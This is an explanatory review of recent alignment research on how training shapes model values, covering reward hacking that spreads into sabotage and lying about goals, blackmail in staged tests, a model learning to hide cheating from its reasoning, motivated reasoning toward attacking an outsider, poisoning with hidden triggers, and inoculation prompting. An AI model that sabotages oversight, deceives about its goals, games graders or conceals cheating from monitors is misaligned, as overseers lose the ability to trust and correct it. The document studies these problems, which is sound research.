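In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks in a realistic training setup and went on to misbehave in other ways. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, described the results in an interview with Qureshi (2026). When the researchers had the model help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. When someone asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned privately that it only wanted as much reward as possible, then told the person it aimed to be helpful and harmless.

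Evans's leading explanation for such effects is that training changes the character the model plays. Pretraining text contains few characters who cheat at programming but are scrupulous about everything else. A generally dishonest character fits the rewarded behavior just as well and is more common in that text, so training may produce it more easily. Evans doesn't regard this as a full explanation, because networks can also learn very narrow habits.

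Retraining may not fully repair the damage. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite the Anthropic study as showing that later corrections worked only in situations resembling chat. Evans's group saw a similar pattern after supervised fine-tuning of a model on recipes in which only the seafood dishes contained poison. The model gave sensible advice about making money quickly, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Developers can retrain a model that has learned the wrong thing, as Belrose and Pope say, but ordinary tests may not show whether the retraining worked.

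The effects of rewarding cheating don't always spread this far. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for cheating on coding tasks, and its cheating rate on one set of impossible programming problems rose from 3 to 38 percent. Yet the model showed almost no sign of becoming broadly malicious, and it took harmful actions only slightly more often in staged dilemmas. The model is fairly small, and the experiment can't show why its result differed from Anthropic's. Developers can limit the spread by telling the model during training that cheating is allowed.

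A model can apparently become much more attentive to its grader without becoming malicious, and this subtler change may be more common. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat. Swapping the grader's supposed preferences changed its behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

Good behavior can also spread beyond the situations used in training. OpenAI researchers found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios improved a model's results on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main result on gpt-oss-20b with only 100 training steps. The model improved in subjects the training hadn't covered and became harder to corrupt with prompts that assigned it a bad character. Two other open models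 improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models have less room to improve.

Even if good and bad behavior spread equally easily, good behavior would be harder to produce. Evans points out that designers want one quite specific kind of good behavior and need it to be extremely reliable, whereas a model can go wrong in many ways.

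### Whether earlier values survive

Results are more hopeful when the reward agrees with the values. Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning aimed at making them harmless. Before that, one had received only general fine-tuning. The other three had also trained on documents about Claude's constitution, and two of these had then trained on better example conversations. The benefits of this earlier training lasted through reinforcement learning, and the models continued to improve. We would expect something similar from the formula, because the same reward multiplies every model's odds by the same factor, so a model that starts ahead stays ahead.

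This result is part of the reason Kutasov and colleagues blame Claude 4's blackmail on gaps in its safety training. They also considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, or whether training for abilities had produced it as a side effect. They rejected both explanations because even the version with only general fine-tuning became better behaved during reinforcement learning. That is good evidence that the safety training hadn't rewarded blackmail, but weaker evidence about the training for abilities, which these runs didn't repeat.

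Another experiment supports the gap explanation more directly. In the blackmail test, the model acts through software tools, which Claude 4's safety training had hardly included. The researchers took ordinary chat tasks containing harmful requests, added descriptions of tools and made the system prompts more varied. The tools were not useful for the requests, and the users' messages stayed the same. Even so, the model improved somewhat faster on the blackmail test and similar ones. Safety training evidently carried over better when it was a little more like agent work.

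Khursheed and colleagues ran a harsher test, in which reward directly contradicted the values. They taught gpt-oss-20b a constitution that forbade helping with serious harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. When the original model, which had no constitution, was rewarded the same way, its rate of harmful answers to new requests like these rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. The models taught the constitution had reached 60 percent by then and caught up by step 120. When the researchers kept rewarding obedience to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65 percent.

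The rule against harm did little to slow this down, since a model whose constitution lacked the rule resisted for about as long as the others. The constitution did change how the models justified their answers. In 92 percent of harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34 percent for the original model. Reward had weakened the rules' effect on behavior without erasing the models' knowledge of them.

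The models with a constitution also learned to cheat on coding tasks when cheating earned a reward. On one set of problems, AI monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's. Mixing in rewarded questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a measure, did not reduce the cheating. But these models still cheated about half as often as the original on short writing tasks, which were very different from the coding problems, so some of the value remained outside the tasks where reward had overcome it.

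A model's values can also fade when no reward works against them. The preference for certain cheeses set out in the constitution mostly survived further reinforcement learning, but the preference for America often weakened, even when the researchers kept rewarding the model for following the constitution. They did not establish why the two differed.

Other studies also have mixed results. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under further reinforcement learning for abilities. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite another in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behavior learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behavior learned in pretraining lasted much better. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when agents learn one task after another, salient features can keep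 new values from forming. Earlier training may therefore help by making some values harder to learn later, but it would also make a mistaken early value harder to replace.

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that values survived in some earlier studies because the later training didn't reward the opposite behavior. This fits most of the evidence but is only limited reassurance, because developers can reward the opposite of what they want without meaning to. The o3 run was meant to improve abilities, but it also made honesty depend more on the grader. Nobody has yet tested Byrnes's prediction by comparing long and short runs on tasks without known loopholes.

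Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Developers could use it to find and change the rewards that cause a bad trait, instead of adding more safety training afterward.

Developers appear to be getting better at preventing cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. Better rewards could explain this, but so could safety training that works mainly on the kinds of task the report covered.

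### A penalty in the wrong place

Designers can also cause trouble by penalizing the wrong thing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. No released model came from the run. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with cheating became 26 percent more common. The share of its cheats that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

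In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty was what made the model stop mentioning it in the other run.

The formula for reward shows how this could happen. If mentioning a cheat costs the model c, then

new odds of silence = old odds of silence × exp(c ÷ β)

The odds of silence rose from about 0.13 to 0.57, a factor of 4.5. In the idealized formula, a penalty of only 1.5β would be enough to produce this increase. A silent cheat that passes the tests gets the same reward as an honest solution, so the penalty does not favor honest work over silent cheating. Google gives this case as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

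## How far a prompt can set a model's motives

Once a model is in use, a prompt can only make it more or less likely to act on dispositions it already has. But designers also use prompts during training, and adding one sentence to a training prompt can change what a model learns from the same examples.

### Giving the assistant another name

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on a scenario in which an AI can sabotage cancer research, and varied the AI's name. The model misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, although the right thing to do was the same every time.

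According to the researchers, safety training had taught good behavior to a character named Claude, and under another name the model partly left that character and fell back on its pretraining prior. If so, the prompt called up a different persona from the same weights. This explanation is plausible, though an unfamiliar name may also make a scenario look more like fiction. The model also misbehaved quite often as Claude, so the name alone was not enough to make it behave well.

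Businesses often choose their own names for the assistants in their products. If a model's good behavior depends partly on its name, renaming it may unintentionally weaken that behavior.

### Facts and instructions in a long task

In a replay that the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the task just as Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. Giving the model evidence that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

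An explicit order not to attack did stop the model in most samples. This suggests that Mythos 5 was strongly disposed to obey a direct order but, in the middle of this task, had little concern for strangers that the facts could bring out. The order might have worked even better in the system prompt or the user's message, where developers usually state such limits.

The model also played down the facts in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, which a person using such tools would also have. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Less capable Claude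 models made fewer of these arguments, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though their evidence for that is indirect.

How well a prompt restrains a model depends heavily on the model. The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each specifying a legitimate target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 5 in 1 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. Better values may not explain all of this difference, since the newer Claude models suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment. GPT-6 Astra usually reasoned that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate is hard to interpret.

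Prompts seem to work better when following them interferes little with the model's task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A model can report a missing file and still do the rest of its work, whereas Mythos 5 would have had to abandon its plan for solving the challenge. The Codex result shows that the models will report obstacles when told to, but not that they will do so in a product whose prompt lacks those instructions.

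### Requesting bad behavior during training

Examples that teach a useful skill sometimes teach a bad habit as well. In 2025, two groups independently found that designers can limit this by asking for the bad habit during training, and both published the method under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. It works as follows:

1. Identify the unwanted behavior in the training examples, such as code that passes the one visible test but fails on any other input.
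2. Add an instruction to each training prompt that asks for this behavior.
3. Train the model on the original responses, without changing them.
4. Leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

The hope is that the model learns to cheat when asked, not as a habit. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by training a small base model, Qwen2-7B, on programming examples in which every answer cheated. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model still did better on new problems than it had before training. The researchers think it learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating answers.

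They also compared inoculation, which uses an instruction during training, with training the model normally and adding a safety instruction, such as a request for a general solution, only when the model was in use. Inoculation did better in all four settings, which covered cheating, flattery, abusive replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When each training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

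The next-token loss helps to explain this. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, the loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to the score the network assigns that token is −(1 − p). So

push toward the token = 1 − p

If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1 percent, training pushes toward that word with a strength of 0.99. If a request for Spanish raises the probability to 95 percent, the push falls to 0.05. The model still gives the capitals a low probability, so training continues to teach them.

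Several results support this explanation. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behavior before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the untrained model ignored the instructions, so its responses could not be used to predict which would work. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction with nearly the same wording gave no protection if it did not mention the unwanted behavior. They also taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish, and the instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. A similar test with a character who wrote in capitals worked less well, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

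The method can also limit the spread of cheating into wider misbehavior. An assistant that cheats without being asked is probably dishonest in other ways, but one that cheats on request may only be obedient, so training on examples of requested cheating is less likely to produce a dishonest character. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning for its commercial models and found that it substantially reduced this spread.

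Designers can't write a prompt that asks for a bad habit they haven't noticed. Tan and colleagues found a partial solution. They added one general instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to three different sets of training examples, and it nearly eliminated the broad misbehavior that each set would otherwise have caused. One set contained nothing harmful, only odd tastes such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. But a model trained this way on insecure code still wrote insecure code, because the instruction described malice and not bad programming.

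Small changes in wording also matter. To stop a model from learning to flatter users, Wichers and colleagues told it during training, "Behave as if the above solution is correct." Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Models may also refuse an instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its first instructions often failed to draw out harmful behavior, perhaps because the models rejected them, but that asking for a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

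### When something resembling the request returns

Inoculation doesn't erase the bad behavior. Tan and colleagues could still bring it back with various prompts, including, to their surprise, "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues studied this in more detail. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. Without inoculation, using that format later made the model take on Hitler's identity. The inoculation instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the researchers asked new questions in the same format, they got these results:

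| Training and test prompt | Says its name is Hitler | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 31% | 11% |
| Inoculation, no system prompt in the test | Almost never | 6% |
| Inoculation, with the same instruction in the test | Nearly 100% | 13% |

These figures leave out one of ten training runs, in which inoculation failed. Some models from the other nine runs also claimed to be Hitler when given the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and the behavior returned only with prompts very similar to that instruction.

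Harmless prompts can have this effect too. After inoculated training on insecure code, models given the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. A business could easily write a prompt like that without knowing how the developer had trained the model.

Most of these experiments trained a model on responses it hadn't written, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on them. With the training instruction restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. Prompts related to that instruction no longer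 had any effect. Training on its own responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so developers can't count on it. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced misalignment further but didn't eliminate it.

Other researchers have looked for ways to control when the behavior returns. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes using an invented word for the special situation in which bad behavior belongs, so that ordinary language would be less likely to trigger it. Every prompt containing the word still made the model behave worse, and prompts saying that the situation did not apply often did too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes another training stage in which the model sees the old instruction but learns to answer as it would without it.

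### Training on responses written under a removed instruction

Designers can also use a temporary instruction to produce good examples. Write c for the instruction, x for the user's request and y for the response. The model first writes

y ~ p( · | c, x ; θ)

The designers then delete c and train the model on x and y alone. If this worked perfectly, the new weights θ′ would give

p(y | x ; θ′) = p(y | c, x ; θ)

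In other words, the model would do without the instruction what it previously did only with it.

Kutasov and colleagues produced their explained refusals this way. They also separately tested each idea in their best instruction, such as honesty or deference to people, but none worked as well as the combination.

The method can only teach responses that the instruction can draw out, which is why the researchers' advice conversations needed a final rewrite. Removing context can also do harm. Tan and colleagues cite a case study in which leaving out explanatory context during training made a model cheat more, even though the researchers had labeled every outcome correctly.

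Kutasov and colleagues also tried an instruction that urged the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. They placed it before very well-behaved responses during training and found that this reduced misbehavior further. The formula for inoculation suggests why. A good response is less likely after a ruthless instruction, so training pushes harder toward it. The three approaches compare as follows:

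| Training responses | Instruction present during training | Intended lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Good, written under a helpful instruction | None | Behave well without being asked |
| Bad | Asks for the bad behavior | Don't misbehave unless asked |
| Good | Urges ruthlessness | Behave well even when urged not to |

### Whether a prompt can hook a value to motivation

Some models resorted to blackmail to keep serving American interests, a goal that came only from their prompt. The prompt could give them this motive only because training had already disposed them to pursue the goals that prompts assign.

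A prompt alone probably can't make a value motivate a model, but it can activate links between values and motivation that training has already formed. This fits the finding that a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior narrowed the gap between Tice's models given examples early in training and those given them late. The late models had learned some of the same behavior and may have needed a stronger cue to show it.

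Developers can reasonably rely on a permanent prompt for simple habits, such as reporting a missing file, where it hardly matters whether the behavior comes from the prompt or the weights. This is riskier for values that have to withstand pressure, because everything else the model reads during a long task also influences it, and a model that strongly prioritizes finishing the task may find reasons to disregard the prompt.

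Prompts matter more during training, because they affect which cues a disposition depends on. Inoculation makes a bad habit depend on a request for it. Ordinary safety training may also have unintentionally made some of Claude's good behavior depend on its name. To make a value hold more widely, designers can train a model to act on it under many names and instructions, including instructions to do the opposite. Repeating the name test on such a model would show whether its good behavior still depends on the name Claude.

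## How much of the training data designers choose and understand

Belrose and Pope say developers have full control over an AI's "sensory environment", and Millidge expected synthetic data to make that control much stronger. Developers do choose which text goes into a training set, but to shape a model's values this way, they also have to know what the text contains and predict what the model will learn from it. Recent work suggests that they are best at choosing the text and worst at predicting its effects on the model.

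### What goes into recent models

Models with published training data give the clearest picture. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares the pretraining data of three:

| Model | Web pages | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Marin | 92.6% | 6.1% |
| SmolLM3 | 79.8% | 12.0% |
| Olmo 3 | 76.9% | 7.1% |

The rest of Olmo 3's data consists of academic papers (12.6 percent) and mathematics (3.4 percent).

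Designers set these proportions, but they didn't write the web pages. They use software that scores quality to choose among the pages, and they can change how often a model trains on each one. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose web data came mostly from the chipmaker Nvidia, which had released it already sorted by quality. The team trained the model several times on the best pages and on pages that AI had rewritten, and left out the large medium-quality group. Designers can be even more selective in midtraining. For Olmo 3's midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues used about 18 million pages from a pool of 965 million high-quality web pages.

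### How much of the text is synthetic

In 2024 Millidge predicted that within a few years many models would train on large amounts of synthetic text, and perhaps on nothing else. Large amounts are now common. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens of web and synthetic text (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). Its developers prepared a mix of 20 trillion tokens and generated more than 8 trillion of them, about two fifths. But Trinity Large, Olmo 3 and Nvidia's models still learn from a great deal of human writing.

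Much of the synthetic text also stays close to human writing. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia produced 2.1 trillion new tokens by having one of Alibaba's Qwen models rewrite fairly good web pages, using five prompts. The pages came from 110 snapshots of the web, the oldest from 2013. A rewritten page keeps most of what the original said, so a model trained on it still learns largely from whoever wrote the original, rather than from something closer to a school curriculum, as Millidge had imagined.

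Nvidia does write some material for a specific purpose. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes synthetic questions and answers based on the practice portions of public tests. In a trial using 100 billion tokens, adding them raised a model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. Most other scores rose by about two points or less.

Developers don't always gain by replacing human text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports training copies of one model on 10 billion tokens of real web text, questions and answers rewritten from web text, or a mix of both. Their average scores on six tests rose from 0.373 to 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439 respectively. The team chose the real text because training on it gave slightly better results on knowledge and mathematics.

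Both trials measured the model's abilities but not how the new text affected its values. Millidge's case for safety depends on designers writing training text with values in mind. Anthropic's documents about its constitution are an example, but they are a tiny amount of text compared with the trillions of tokens that developers rewrite to make models more capable.

### Knowing what the text contains

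A person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 50,000 years to read Nvidia's 2.1 trillion new tokens. Developers therefore rely on software and samples, and sometimes find problems late. Nvidia had already begun training Nemotron 3 Nano when it discovered that its quality filters had given high scores to some translated advertisements and everyday conversations. For the synthetic text in Indian languages described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), people reviewed only samples, which they used to improve the prompts and automatic checks.

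Even the quantities of data can be uncertain. Nvidia's stated shares for that training run are settings for how often to draw from each source, not a count of what the model received. The German-English model's developers describe most of their token counts as close approximations.

Developers read samples and search with software to find text that might give a model bad values, including text that somebody has planted. Researchers have found that a small number of planted documents can affect even a large model, for example by making it respond to a hidden trigger. If someone slipped 200 such pages into Olmo 3's pool of 965 million, reviewers who read one page in every 10,000 would read almost 100,000 pages and have about a 2 percent chance of seeing any of the planted ones. Software can search many more pages, but only for signs that someone has specified.

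### Removing a subject

Designers have more control over what a model doesn't know. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by removing text that might help someone make biological weapons. They used harmless but related biology as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, and filtered the data in three steps:

1. An AI model listed key terms from 24,453 biology documents.
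2. Software kept every training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92 percent of the pretraining documents.
3. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labeled documents, decided which of the remaining documents to keep.

The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used in training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the list of terms flagged. They then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens.

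The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that didn't show the possible answers together, but their general knowledge was unharmed. Filtering was also harder to undo than other safeguards, which researchers can usually remove with a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models still resisted relearning the missing biology after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of it.

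This strongly supports Millidge's claim that designers can leave out unwanted knowledge, at least for specialized facts in a small model. But when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented this. None of the defenses worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

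O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false biology, which is relevant to Millidge's plan to raise models with a few chosen false beliefs. Adding the documents worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on them often improved the models' scores on real biology. The researchers think the documents may have helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. On the original test, always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right. The researchers also suspect that rewriting each document separately left the false information too inconsistent to believe, so a more careful attempt might succeed.

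### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro could still hack

Removing training data had much less effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking as post-training increased, and traced this to security material in the general midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

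Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results, all from Moonshot's own test:

| Model | Tasks solved |
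|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of its gain over Kimi K3. Moonshot has not explained why the effect was so small. One of several plausible reasons is that the removal came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the start.

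Most of what a model needs for hacking is also general skill. It has to read an unfamiliar program, work out what it does and keep trying until something works, and Moonshot kept training those abilities. Facts about a virus are much harder to work out from general knowledge. Moonshot's test also supplies the source code and a hint, much like the biology test that gave O'Brien's filtered models the answer in the prompt.

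The scores may also understate the effect. With the removal, the model's failure rate doubled from 9.5 percent of the tasks to 19 percent, and the difference might have been larger on a harder test.

In *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot says it does not want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures, the removal took the model's cyber capability from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it.

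Dishonesty is probably more like hacking than like facts about viruses. A model that understands what people believe and can plan ahead can work out how to mislead them without being shown an example. This is another reason to doubt that designers can make a model good by removing examples of bad behavior, and it fits Tice's finding that adding good examples worked better.

### What models learn from a few bad examples

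Designers may know exactly what is in a small dataset and still be surprised by what a model learns from it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment.

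Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known figure, a 20 percent rate of misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that the group that reported it had selected for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

The insecure code alone did not cause the change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. The change apparently depended on what the answers implied about the assistant that gave them. Dubiński and colleagues later found that the model trained on the educational examples could also misbehave, but only when a prompt resembled its training.

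Training a model on bad advice has the same effect as training it on bad code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI researchers trained models on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and that all eight sets made the models broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so the more harmful examples are also harder to catch by reading them.

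It is hard to predict which models will react this way. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only two showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. One was DeepSeek-V3.1, which was asked to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". It wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Models that had behaved better before training tended to worsen more, though the researchers caution that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

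### Harmless examples with harmful lessons

Training data can produce a bad character even if it contains no bad examples. In late 2025, Owain Evans's group found that training a model on 90 harmless facts made it identify as Hitler. In the interview with Qureshi, Evans said the model also expressed Hitler's political views, although the researchers had carefully kept politics out of the training data. They got a similar effect with US presidents, including early ones who appear much less often in pretraining text.

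A little arithmetic shows why checking each example separately doesn't help. Suppose that each fact is true of one person in ten, and that the facts are independent. Any one of them reveals almost nothing. But roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and 11 such facts together would be enough to pick out about one of them:

100,000,000,000 × (1 ÷ 10)¹¹ = 1

A model can make this inference because it learned enough history in pretraining, but a filter that checks one fact at a time cannot.

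A trait can also pass between models through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Software discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
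4. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats.
5. Researchers ask the student about its favorite animal.

If a student model is trained on numbers written by a teacher model that prefers cats, the student often names cats as its favorite animal. Evans suggests that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes. The student partly recreates the preference by learning to write similar numbers. The effect is strongest when both models come from the same base model.

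Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. Most of these experiments on open models use LoRA, a cheap method that leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × BA

Here B and A are two narrow tables of numbers, r is their width and α sets the strength of the correction. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while B and A together contain only 64,000 when r = 8. The researchers found that subliminal learning was usually strongest at intermediate values of r and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in up to 98 percent of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13 percent without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 9 percent.

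This is reassuring for developers who train all of a model's weights. It's unclear whether it applies to OpenAI's models, where Cloud's group found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not say how its fine-tuning service works. Nief and colleagues also found that random choices in generating the numbers mattered much more than those in training the student. Designers can therefore use the same procedure twice and get datasets with different effects.

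### Testing for surprises before release

Researchers found all of these effects by experiment, so developers can look for them before releasing a model. Belrose has asked why anyone should expect damage that developers couldn't notice in training and testing. Schreiber and Goldstein, whose results support this doubt, saved copies of each model during its 43 steps of training on insecure code. In the runs where broad misalignment appeared, the last copy without it had learned 93 percent of the task on average, so a developer who tests during training can stop before misalignment appears.

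The researchers' method requires training a second model on secure code for comparison and testing both models repeatedly during training. That isn't much to ask of a large company, but it may not be enough. When the researchers used prompts designed to bring out bad behavior, one of the models whose training they had stopped early behaved about as badly as the fully trained version.

It is also possible to estimate how many tests developers need. If a model misbehaves with probability p in a certain kind of situation, the chance that n independent tests all look fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring this below 5 percent, developers need roughly

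n = 3 ÷ p

Evans worries about even a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious misbehavior, because a billion people might use the model. Developers could easily run the roughly 3,000 tests needed to rule that out, but those tests would cover only one kind of situation, which the developers have to think of first.

In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with poisonous seafood recipes, the model gave a misaligned answer 8.7 percent of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, so 33 tests of that prompt would probably have revealed the fault. It never gave one when the user was bored on a road trip, so asking only about road trips would have missed the fault.

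The researchers also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25 percent. Some misalignment remained in this format when only 5 percent of the examples were insecure. In another experiment, they trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations, and it still misbehaved when prompts contained cues related to code. This is the kind of specific reason Belrose asked for, although researchers found the hidden behavior once they knew what was in the training data. Developers who know their data can design tests around it, so not knowing the data also weakens testing.

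Researchers would like to detect such problems without guessing the right question. Evans describes "persona vectors", patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice, which researchers can monitor and adjust. Evans's group has also worked on "activation oracles", models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. They can recover information that a model is hiding, but their explanations are sometimes made up. Evans is less optimistic about using them to find a hidden trigger while it is inactive. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another method, which compares the changes in a model's weights with a known direction of misalignment. It can give a warning during training, but researchers have tried it only on models with up to 7 billion weights. All of these tools examine a model that has already begun to learn, so none of them lets designers predict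 from a dataset what character it will produce.

Some surprises do become public. Evans's group asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who said they might invest in Anthropic, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI.

### Expense, competition and other companies' models

Removing text is cheap, but finding out what the removal did costs much more because it requires training a second model for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues could afford this with small models, and Moonshot did it for the later stages of training. Repeating all of pretraining for a leading model would roughly double one of its largest expenses. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the results.

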